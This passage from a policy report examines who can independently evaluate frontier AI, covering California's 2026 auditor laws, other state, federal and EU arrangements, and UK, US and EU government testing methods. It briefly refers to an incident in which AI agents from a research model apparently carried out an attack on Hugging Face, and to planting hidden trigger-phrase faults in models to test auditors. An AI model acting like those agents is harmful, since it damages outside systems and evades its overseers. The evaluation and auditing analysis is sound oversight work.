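Even with good written terms, an evaluator learns a great deal from employees who explain how systems work and which records exist. METR, for example, had to ask OpenAI's researchers how the company had assembled its sets of transcripts.

An employee who talks to an outsider may not know which details the company's rules allow them to share. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but its condition against retaliation protects only the evaluators. An agreement could state what employees may discuss with a named evaluator and name someone they can ask if unsure. The evaluator would then get more candid answers, and the company would have a clearer rule to enforce against real leaks.

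### Who else could do this work?

METR is a small non-profit. Companies could also bring in certification firms, universities, national laboratories or competitors. California's 2026 laws deal with formal accreditation, but a company that wants a credible outside check also has to weigh what each kind of organisation knows and whom it depends on. The judgements in the table are rough and partly based on the cases from other industries.

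| Possible witness | Expertise | Main conflict of interest | Security clearance | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on how models behave, but with few staff | They need companies to invite them back | Varies, and few may have it | Good, if the contract allows it |
| Audit and certification firms | Strong on records and procedures, often weaker on frontier models | They earn fees and may sell the company other services | Some can supply cleared staff | Poor, since reports usually belong to the client |
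| Universities | Deep but specialised, and often slow | Research grants, and jobs for students | Uncommon, and awkward for international teams | Strongest by tradition |
| National laboratories | Strong on weapons science and large computers | Their government may also be a customer of the company | Common | Limited when results are classified |
| Rival developers | Strongest on building and testing models | They compete with the company | Varies | Depends on what both companies agree |

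Security clearance, a government's permission to see classified information, matters most for tests of weapons knowledge. An evaluator checking the accuracy of a model's advice on nuclear weapons may need information that no university or non-profit can legally give them. A national laboratory is the natural choice for such tests, though it may be able to publish little more than its conclusion. Clearance would have helped much less in the Hugging Face investigation, where the main obstacles were commercial secrecy and the amount of material.

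Universities are well placed to test a product when outsiders can obtain it without the maker's help. West Virginia University could publish its results on Volkswagen's diesels because its researchers had rented or borrowed the cars and had no obligations to the company. A university that needs transcripts from inside an AI company loses much of this advantage because it has to sign the same kind of confidentiality agreement as any other outside evaluator.

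AI evaluators could learn from certification firms, which know how to trace a batch of parts or an invoice through a company's files. An investigator trained in audit might have concentrated on the alert of 27 June and asked who saw it and what they were told. But TÜV Rheinland's auditors never had PIP's implants examined, which shows the risk of hiring a firm for its procedures alone.

Rival AI companies have staff and equipment that other evaluators lack, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they tested each other's released models in 2025. But few companies would let a competitor read 1,300 transcripts from an unreleased research model, and the competitor's staff would return to their own work knowing what they had learned.

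A mixed team would probably be best for investigating an incident like July's, with a non-profit to study the models' behaviour, a security firm to trace the break-in and an auditor to examine the company's decisions. OpenAI used METR and Redwood for the first task and CrowdStrike to help validate its own findings, but METR could not assess how the company had responded to the early warnings. Each additional organisation could also leak secrets, so Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need for their part of the work. At least one member would still have to see everything, because an alert that looks minor to a security specialist might be important to someone who has read what the agents were planning that day.

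## California's 2026 laws: deciding who may verify AI systems

OpenAI let METR investigate at the company, and METR needed no approval from a public authority. California is now setting up a form of official approval. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate expert evaluators, called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Neither law requires developers to have their AI checked.

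### Designation under SB 813

The state's Government Operations Agency will choose the IVOs. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. That deadline covers only the rules, so the first designations could come later.

OSHA recognises UL to test heaters against standards that already exist. An IVO will have to bring its own tests. Each applicant must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the agency must then judge whether they are any good. It has to consider at least four things:

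- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them
- whether it employs, or can call on, people with enough technical expertise
- whether it manages conflicts of interest, so that financial relationships do not affect its judgement
- whether it is free from the control of the company it assesses and does not depend on that company for its operations or management

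The law sets no minimum for the first two. The agency could decide that "sufficient technical expertise" requires a team of virologists and security researchers, or that an IT consultancy whose staff have taken a course is enough.

An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. As in Gujarat, though, an IVO that reports bad results still risks losing the client.

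Each IVO must also report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any changes in its governance or funding. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any company. An IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

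### Registration under AB 1405

SB 813 is voluntary for evaluators as well as developers. Under AB 1405, however, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* in California from 1 January 2029 without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The agency does not have to check that the auditors it registers are competent, so registration is not accreditation. To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. It must show its registration number in all its advertising. The agency's website will carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see an official number in an advertisement may assume that the agency endorses the auditor.

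The conduct rules do more. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary fees do not count
- audit its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the same company
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit
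- let anyone on the audit seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way

An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets an auditor start work for the company the next working day after delivering a favourable report, provided that nobody discussed the job beforehand. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them.

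The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the available evidence or access, as METR's report on OpenAI did. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company and does not require anyone to publish it.

An earlier version also restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. The enacted text has no such rule, so confidentiality will depend mostly on the contract, which companies can make strict. Dropping the rule helps auditors little, because neither law gives them a right to publish.

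Registration could be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower estimate, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford far more easily than a small non-profit.

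### What counts as a covered audit

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a developer has procedures for running the tests promised in its framework would seem to be covered. A university that measures how much a model could help someone make a weapon is probably not conducting a covered audit, because it is testing the model rather than the company's controls. The agency will need to clarify this boundary before 2029, when an unregistered tester who conducts a covered audit would be breaking the law.

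In 2025, the draft definition included only audits that a state statute required, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. That would have covered almost nothing, because California had not enacted any such requirement. A later draft of SB 813 covered audits of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final wording instead covers audits of the company's procedures.

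Auditing a company's procedures can be worthwhile, although the PIP case shows the danger of auditing procedures alone. An audit of OpenAI's procedures could have covered the company's response to early warnings, which was outside METR's terms. But it would not show how a model behaves unless the auditor also tested the model or obtained reliable tests from someone else.

### The legal protection that SB 813 lost

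SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators then replaced its contents with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models under the state attorney general's supervision. These bodies could also have withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. The plan offered developers protection from lawsuits as an incentive, but the legislature weakened that protection in stages.

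| Version of SB 813 | Effect if someone sued over an injury caused by AI |
|---|---|
| First AI version | Certification was a defence to liability |
| Next version | The court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise |
| Later versions | No special protection for certified developers |
| Enacted law | The court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case |

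Suppose an AI agent controlling factory equipment injures a worker, and internal emails show that the developer ignored warnings. Under the first version, the developer could have defended itself by producing its certificate. Under the second, the worker could have used the emails to overcome the presumption. Under the enacted law, the certificate and the emails are both simply evidence.

Serious arguments supported the protection. Assessments cost money and may turn up unwelcome facts, so a voluntary scheme needs to offer developers something in return. A developer that knew what a court would accept as reasonable care could also plan for it. Better-tested products would also protect some people from harm, so they would never need to sue.

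Certifiers would have been selling legal protection to the companies that chose and paid them. Developers would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the consequences of a certifier's mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

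California was right to drop the protection, at least for now. Nobody yet knows whether models that pass an IVO's assessment cause less harm than those that fail, so there is little basis for letting a pass decide a lawsuit. But the law now gives developers only a weak reason to hire an IVO, and an unfavourable report might help someone who sues them, so demand will have to come from customers, insurers or other laws.

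### Objections from industry and civil society

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, records most of the industry's complaints. At that stage, the bill would have had a seven-member state commission publish two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not understand AI auditing in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned of conflicting state rules and pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut.

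The final law largely met both objections. It creates no commission and sets no higher standard. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Where practicable, the agency must also follow existing audit frameworks and accept reports that a company has already commissioned for similar purposes. These changes also removed the state's duty to write standards for testing AI, one of the bill's main purposes.

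Industry groups had made a more basic argument in a joint letter against AB 1405, writing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct and too few resources for complex work. The committee drew the opposite conclusion, that if a lack of credible auditors was what kept the legislature from requiring audits, the state should first establish who could do them. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bills, made a similar case.

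Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* compares IVOs with financial auditors and UL. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it has a stake in the comparison. Fathom is right that investors and shoppers rely on these institutions without thinking about them. But the accounting reforms described in the paper include one that Congress passed after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. The United States had by then regulated company accounts for almost 70 years, and official rules about auditors did not prevent those failures. UL's example is also less encouraging than it looks, because frontier models have no agreed safety test like the one for toasters.

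Civil society groups worry more about audits that are too easy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. California's definition of a covered audit carries a similar risk, since an auditor can complete one without testing the AI system. A narrow definition does make audits easier to specify and check. The best remedy is for the auditor to state plainly what the audit left out, in a statement that people outside the company can see.

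### Other answers to the same question

California has specified who may verify AI systems but does not require developers to use those verifiers. Illinois did nearly the reverse in July 2026, when it required large frontier developers to have annual audits. Other proposals combine rules on who may verify with requirements to be verified in different ways.

| Arrangement | Must developers use an outsider? | Who decides whether the outsider is suitable? | Status in early December 2026 |
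|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A state agency designates IVOs, and auditors of compliance must register | Law, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yes, every year | The developer hires an auditor, who must follow generally accepted auditing standards | Law |
| White House accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | Not specified | Signed by six companies |
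| Massachusetts Senate provision | Yes, for an annual audit and for more frequent risk evaluations | The developer, under standards that the attorney general would publish | Under negotiation with the House |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre would license IVOs | Discussion draft |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions, for companies that sign | The developer, using the code's criteria | In use |

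The White House accord leaves the most undecided. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord sets out four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

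Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define a qualified assessor, independence or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct, because a company could satisfy the accord's wording with a week-long review of its documents.

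The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated 23 July, is the most demanding of the state measures. It would require an outside evaluation of catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted reports, and could question the company. They would publish their own findings, including any disagreement with the developer about the risk and an opinion on the developer's redactions.

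Its independence test is also stricter than California's. The evaluator would have to be financially independent of the developer, whereas SB 813 mentions only operational and management dependence and otherwise relies on managing conflicts of interest. The developer could pay the evaluator only if the state had not set up another source of money. The attorney general would explore licensing and pooled funding, and could publish ratings of evaluators. Basing a rating partly on how often an evaluator had found real problems would give evaluators a reason to look hard for them, an incentive that neither California law provides.

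The amendment lets developers restrict note-taking and require that reviews take place on their premises. This would make it harder for evaluators to recheck details later, as METR found at OpenAI.

The measure may not survive. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported that it was part of an economic development bill and that the House version had no equivalent. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree. OpenAI warned that the state's proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Anthropic took a different side from Google and OpenAI (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*).

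The amendment resembles the policy framework that Anthropic published in June, which makes the company's position less surprising. Both call for evaluators to judge the rigour of a developer's risk report and the importance of its redactions, and both propose exploring licences and pooled funding. Anthropic later circulated a looser draft federal bill in Congress. According to The Next Web in October, the bill would have required no licence for evaluators and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

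Not requiring licences helps while there are so few evaluators, because a new non-profit could start work without waiting for a regulator to set up an application process. But the developer would then be the main judge of whether its own evaluator was competent.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers choose their evaluators, but gives them criteria. Outside evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that the code sets out when companies need an independent assessment. A company can do without one if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case,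 it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That exception makes sense given the shortage of evaluators, but a company may also fail to find a qualified one because it offers poor terms.

Money is part of the reason for the shortage. Tech Policy Press observes that many evaluators are small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. This would remove the developer's control over payment, as in Gujarat, but an evaluator that lost its accreditation would also lose its income. The clearinghouse would need a fair appeals process and funding that AI companies could not withdraw.

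The small number of developers also makes a competitive market for evaluators hard to sustain. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each were evaluated every 120 days, they would need about 15 evaluations a year in total. The institute suggests that, for so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

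### How much an audit establishes

Even a well-qualified evaluator can do a shallow assessment. SB 813 provides for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) but not for grading their individual assessments, so the same IVO could spend three days at one company and six months at another.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. AAL-2 and AAL-3 provide increasing assurance, and AAL-4 involves continuous checks designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

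A reader of a short audit has to trust that the company supplied the relevant records and that nothing important changed after the auditors left. METR's cross-check of OpenAI's records only partly solved the first problem. Deeper access and repeated visits reduce the need for trust, because a company would have to keep a false account consistent across more systems and for longer. Even with the most thorough audit, a reader would have to trust that the auditors were honest and looked for the right hazards.

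Printing an assurance level, such as AAL-2, on the front of each audit report would take little effort and would improve the White House accord, since readers could see whether two companies' audits were comparable. The level would be less useful as a target, because once customers expected AAL-2, companies might buy the cheapest audit that qualified.

### Can accreditation come before test standards?

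An assessor can judge a laboratory that tests heaters because a published standard specifies how to run the tests. No equivalent standard exists for deciding whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective AI assessment as an open technical problem and notes that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what their designers intend. AB 1405 allows for missing standards by requiring auditors to follow recognised ones only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

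Even now, the agency can check whether an evaluator protects confidential material, keeps proper records, discloses its funding and has staff with relevant experience. It could also designate evaluators for narrow tasks, such as measuring hacking ability, instead of for AI safety in general. Standards are arriving sooner for some commercial products than for catastrophic risks. Desai describes a new service that combines an accountant's review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

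For the harder judgements, California could borrow the proficiency tests that IECEE uses for manufacturers' laboratories. The agency could plant ten known faults in an openly available model, such as a hidden instruction to give dangerous advice after a particular phrase, and give every applicant two weeks to find them. If one applicant found eight and another found two, the agency would have good evidence that the first was more skilled, even without a definition of a safe model. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training, and the agency would have to invent new ones for each test. SB 813 does not mention such a test, but its instruction to develop application requirements seems broad enough to allow one.

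Designating evaluators too early could also entrench today's methods, because the first IVOs would have a commercial interest in the tests that got them designated. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly but sets no expiry date for designations. The first version of the bill to address AI limited each designation to three years. The agency could restore that limit in its rules and require evaluators to show at each renewal that they can still find faults in the newest models.

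## Government testing of frontier AI models in the UK, the US and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models before release when developers agree. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models on the European market without the developers' consent, but it does not approve models in advance.

Two of the three bodies have changed their names as governments' priorities have shifted. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order in September to stop using "Artificial Intelligence".

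| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The EU's AI Act |
| Who chooses the models | The institute, from what developers will share | CAISI and developers, by agreement | The office, on grounds set out in the Act |
| Who chooses the tests | The institute | CAISI, with other agencies building secret hacking tests | The office or experts it appoints |
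| When | Before and after release | Before and after release | Mainly once a model is on the market |
| Depth of access | Varies by agreement | Often models with safeguards reduced or removed | Up to and including source code |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | No | No | It can lead to restriction or withdrawal |

NHTSA can test a car without the maker's help because it buys one from a dealer. Nobody can buy an unreleased AI model, so a government that wants to test one needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

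### How the UK institute tests a model

The AI Security Institute described its methods in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power needed to train them as a rough guide to identify them. It acknowledged that this could miss other dangerous models. Its priorities were to test whether models could help with chemical, biological and computer attacks, how they could affect society, how well they could act without supervision, and how strong developers' safeguards were.

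Suppose a developer offers the institute a new model a few weeks before release, and the institute wants to know whether an inexperienced criminal could use it to break into a company's network. Its staff would first work out the steps of such an attack and where an AI model could help. They might then take their prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI models, because an expert's questions could draw out help that a beginner would not think to ask for.

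The first tier of testing is automated. In one kind of task, called *capture the flag*, the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, so a program can check whether it succeeded. Another AI model marks written answers using a scoring guide written by human experts, and the institute calibrates that model's marks against the experts' marks. These tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.

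Suppose the new model finds 20 of 40 flags and the best earlier model found 12. With only 40 tasks, two equally good models would differ by that much roughly one time in 15, so the apparent improvement from 30% to 50% could be due to chance. The institute also compares models with people, either experts or beginners depending on the danger being tested. If beginners working alone find two flags, a model that finds 20 could be a great help to them.

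A surprising or worrying result leads to the second tier, which takes another one to two weeks. Staff adjust the prompts and tools to get the model's best performance and read examples of its work. They might find that in six of the 20 failed attempts, the model had identified the weakness but one of the institute's own tools had crashed. If the model succeeds in all six once they repair the tool, its score rises to 26 out of 40. To avoid inflating the score, the institute makes these adjustments on different tasks from the ones it uses for the final result.

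The third tier can take several weeks. Domain experts probe the model at length, and the institute may run an *uplift study*, which compares people using the model with people using existing tools such as internet search. If 18 of 30 beginners complete a harmless stand-in task with the model and nine of 30 complete it with a search engine, the model has doubled the success rate. An uplift study addresses the original question much more directly than a count of flags does, but it is too slow to repeat for every danger.

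The tiers save time, but a model that wrongly passes the first tier may never reach the others. The institute called it an open scientific question how far quick tests could replace slow ones. For instance, a model could do badly on automated questions because nobody corrects its early mistakes, yet be very useful to an expert who knows how to correct them.

The institute chooses its own tasks, so it can test for hazards that the developer's tests leave out, whereas a witness would be limited to the developer's procedure. But the institute thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify that a model was safe. It also could not say it had found the upper limit of what a determined user could get from a model. In its later hacking test, for example, scores were still rising at the largest computing budget it tried.

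### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic and OpenAI announced research and testing agreements with it in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

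NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This matters for tests of dangerous skills, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of a virus if it refuses to discuss the subject. A criminal who later gets round the refusal could obtain help that testers of the ordinary version never saw.

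The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Their stated aims include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of how American AI compares with foreign AI. CAISI therefore partly advises the government on international competition in AI, and some of its tests may be more useful for comparing American and foreign systems than for judging whether a product is safe to release.

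### The voluntary framework that nobody can read

The US government added a second arrangement in 2026, mainly because of concerns about hacking. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), the administration first became alarmed over Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had kept from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up voluntary reviews of the most capable models.

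The order tells several agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

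Thirty days is short by the UK institute's 2024 timetable. If the tiers ran one after another, the first two would take at least two weeks. That would leave at most a little over two weeks for the third tier's uplift studies and expert probing, which can take several weeks. The US government could run the tiers at the same time or skip the third. It could also start earlier with companies that already have agreements with CAISI.

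The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or require approval before release. It also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was only mediocre at hacking would not qualify for these reviews. CAISI's agreements are broader and could cover such a model.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and presented it to companies three days later. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

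Some details have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the government would store models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who used them and involve various officials in reviews instead of a single office. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September found that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents involving unreleased models. The attack on Hugging Face in July was such an incident. The White House had not let attendees scan or photograph the final text, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

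Governments have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models on them and hackers could learn from them. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. A young company that was not invited to the meeting cannot tell what it would be volunteering for, and outsiders cannot judge whether the government has enough time and access for a serious test. OSHA, by contrast, publishes its rules for certifiers, down to the number of factory visits a year, though the test reports stay confidential.

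Six companies signed a separate White House accord in September, and the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they keep to it.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and gets its powers from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU. Developers have extra duties if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

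If the office suspects that a developer has underestimated how much its model helps with cyberattacks, it can start with an informal discussion of the developer's internal tests. It can then use Article 91 to demand the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.

Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model if the documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through the kind of API that customers use or by other technical means, including source code. In the terms of the RUSI paper on access levels, this access could range from black-box questions to something close to white-box inspection.

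If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, Article 93 lets the Commission call on the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access, supplies false information or ignores such a call risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When OpenAI's first data proved too thin, METR could only offer to say publicly what was missing. The AI Office could have demanded the rest and fined the company for refusing, a power that Gujarat's auditors also lacked. It could also have set its own questions and dates, at least for a model covered by the Act. But Parliament and member states designed these powers for models on the market, so they may not cover a research model that never leaves the company, like the one behind most of July's attack.

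The office can bring in outside experts. In June 2026, Stan reported, the EU appointed 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, to the scientific panel that the Act created. Panel members can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and they can ask the Commission to request information they need. The Commission may also appoint experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. These experts would not be working for a developer, unlike the external evaluators hired by developers that follow the EU code of practice.

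By early December the office had held these enforcement powers for only four months, and there was little public evidence of how it was using them. Enforcement powers have gone unused in Europe before. The EU banned defeat devices in vehicles in 2007, but several national authorities never looked for them. The AI Act also sets no testing quotas like those the EU later set for vehicles, so the office could legally go years without evaluating a model.

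Timing also limits the powers, because a developer does not have to wait for the office's approval before launching a model. A bad test result will therefore usually come after people have begun using it. That may be soon enough if the model runs only on the company's servers, because the company can switch it off. If the weights are free to download, copies will remain in circulation whatever the Commission orders.

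### Have government tests changed anything?

OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The government's testers made the product safer by finding flaws that OpenAI's own checks had missed, but this falls well short of holding back a release.

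The US government has also restricted releases, but apparently by other means. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, because it feared that foreign adversaries would use the model to attack American companies and infrastructure. It later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE reported both decisions without attributing either to a government test. Officials may well have seen CAISI's findings, but the published reasons do not show that a test led to either decision.

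These decisions make the voluntary framework look less voluntary. The executive order does not allow officials to block a model for failing a test, but the same government can use export controls and considerable informal pressure against a company. This will presumably affect whether a developer offers its next model for review. It might cooperate more readily, or it might worry that a candid test would give officials a reason to act.

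It is also hard to find out whether a government test has contradicted a developer's safety claim, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If CAISI had told a company that its biology safeguards were much weaker than advertised, customers would probably not know.

### Secrets, and having no client

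Governments have knowledge that private evaluators mostly lack. A tester judging whether a model's advice would help someone attack a power station needs to know how such attacks work and who is capable of them. The UK institute wrote that detailed work on these routes to harm often requires highly sensitive information. CAISI can test in classified settings, and the NSA can compare a model's hacking skill with techniques that no public benchmark could include. The EU's office is in a weaker position to do such testing because national security remains the responsibility of member states.

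The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check the tests. A classified benchmark could contain errors like those in FrontierMath's hidden problems, and far fewer people would be able to notice them. The government could reduce this risk by asking security-cleared scientists from outside the testing agencies to review a sample of the tasks each year.

The companies also do not pay CAISI or the UK institute for a result, and cannot hire a more lenient competitor instead. In the Gujarat experiment, removing auditors' dependence on the firms they audited and checking their work got rid of most false reports.

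But where access is voluntary, testers still face a weaker version of the same pressure, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, or share it a week before launch instead of a month. The UK institute lists being a "constructive partner" to developers among the benefits of independent testing. That may be the best way to get flaws fixed, but METR, which also depends on being invited back, acknowledged that its relationship with OpenAI had influenced how it drafted its report. No government tester has publicly acknowledged a similar influence, but there is no good reason to think civil servants are immune to it.

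### When another government closes the door

The UK institute's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic appears to have complied, and did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

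The quality of the institute's work and its relations with Anthropic do not seem to have been at issue. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. But a delay of a few weeks could mean that the institute tests a model only after release, when its findings can no longer influence the launch.

A British law requiring access would only partly solve this. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would give companies that want British customers a strong reason to cooperate. But it could not force an American company to break American export controls. If those controls blocked the test, the company would have to leave the British market or wait for US permission. The EU's office could face the same conflict if it demanded deep access to a model that the US government regarded as a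 security secret.

### Political control in Washington

CAISI has better access to American models but less protection from its own government. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

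The move has some merit, because test results are of little use if nobody consults the agency that holds them. Some people argue that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

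Cairncross's position is particularly awkward because he now helps to supervise the people who test the companies' models, after his office presented the testing framework to the companies and asked two of them to keep their models from the British institute. The June order that started the reviews describes American AI dominance as a goal. An official who wants American companies to stay ahead and also oversees the checks on their products has a conflict of interest, even though no company is paying him.

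CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The EU's car rules separate market surveillance from approval. A similar separation in the US, with a fixed-term director and a duty to publish at least a summary of each test, would make political interference harder and more visible.

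### Too little money for the pace of releases

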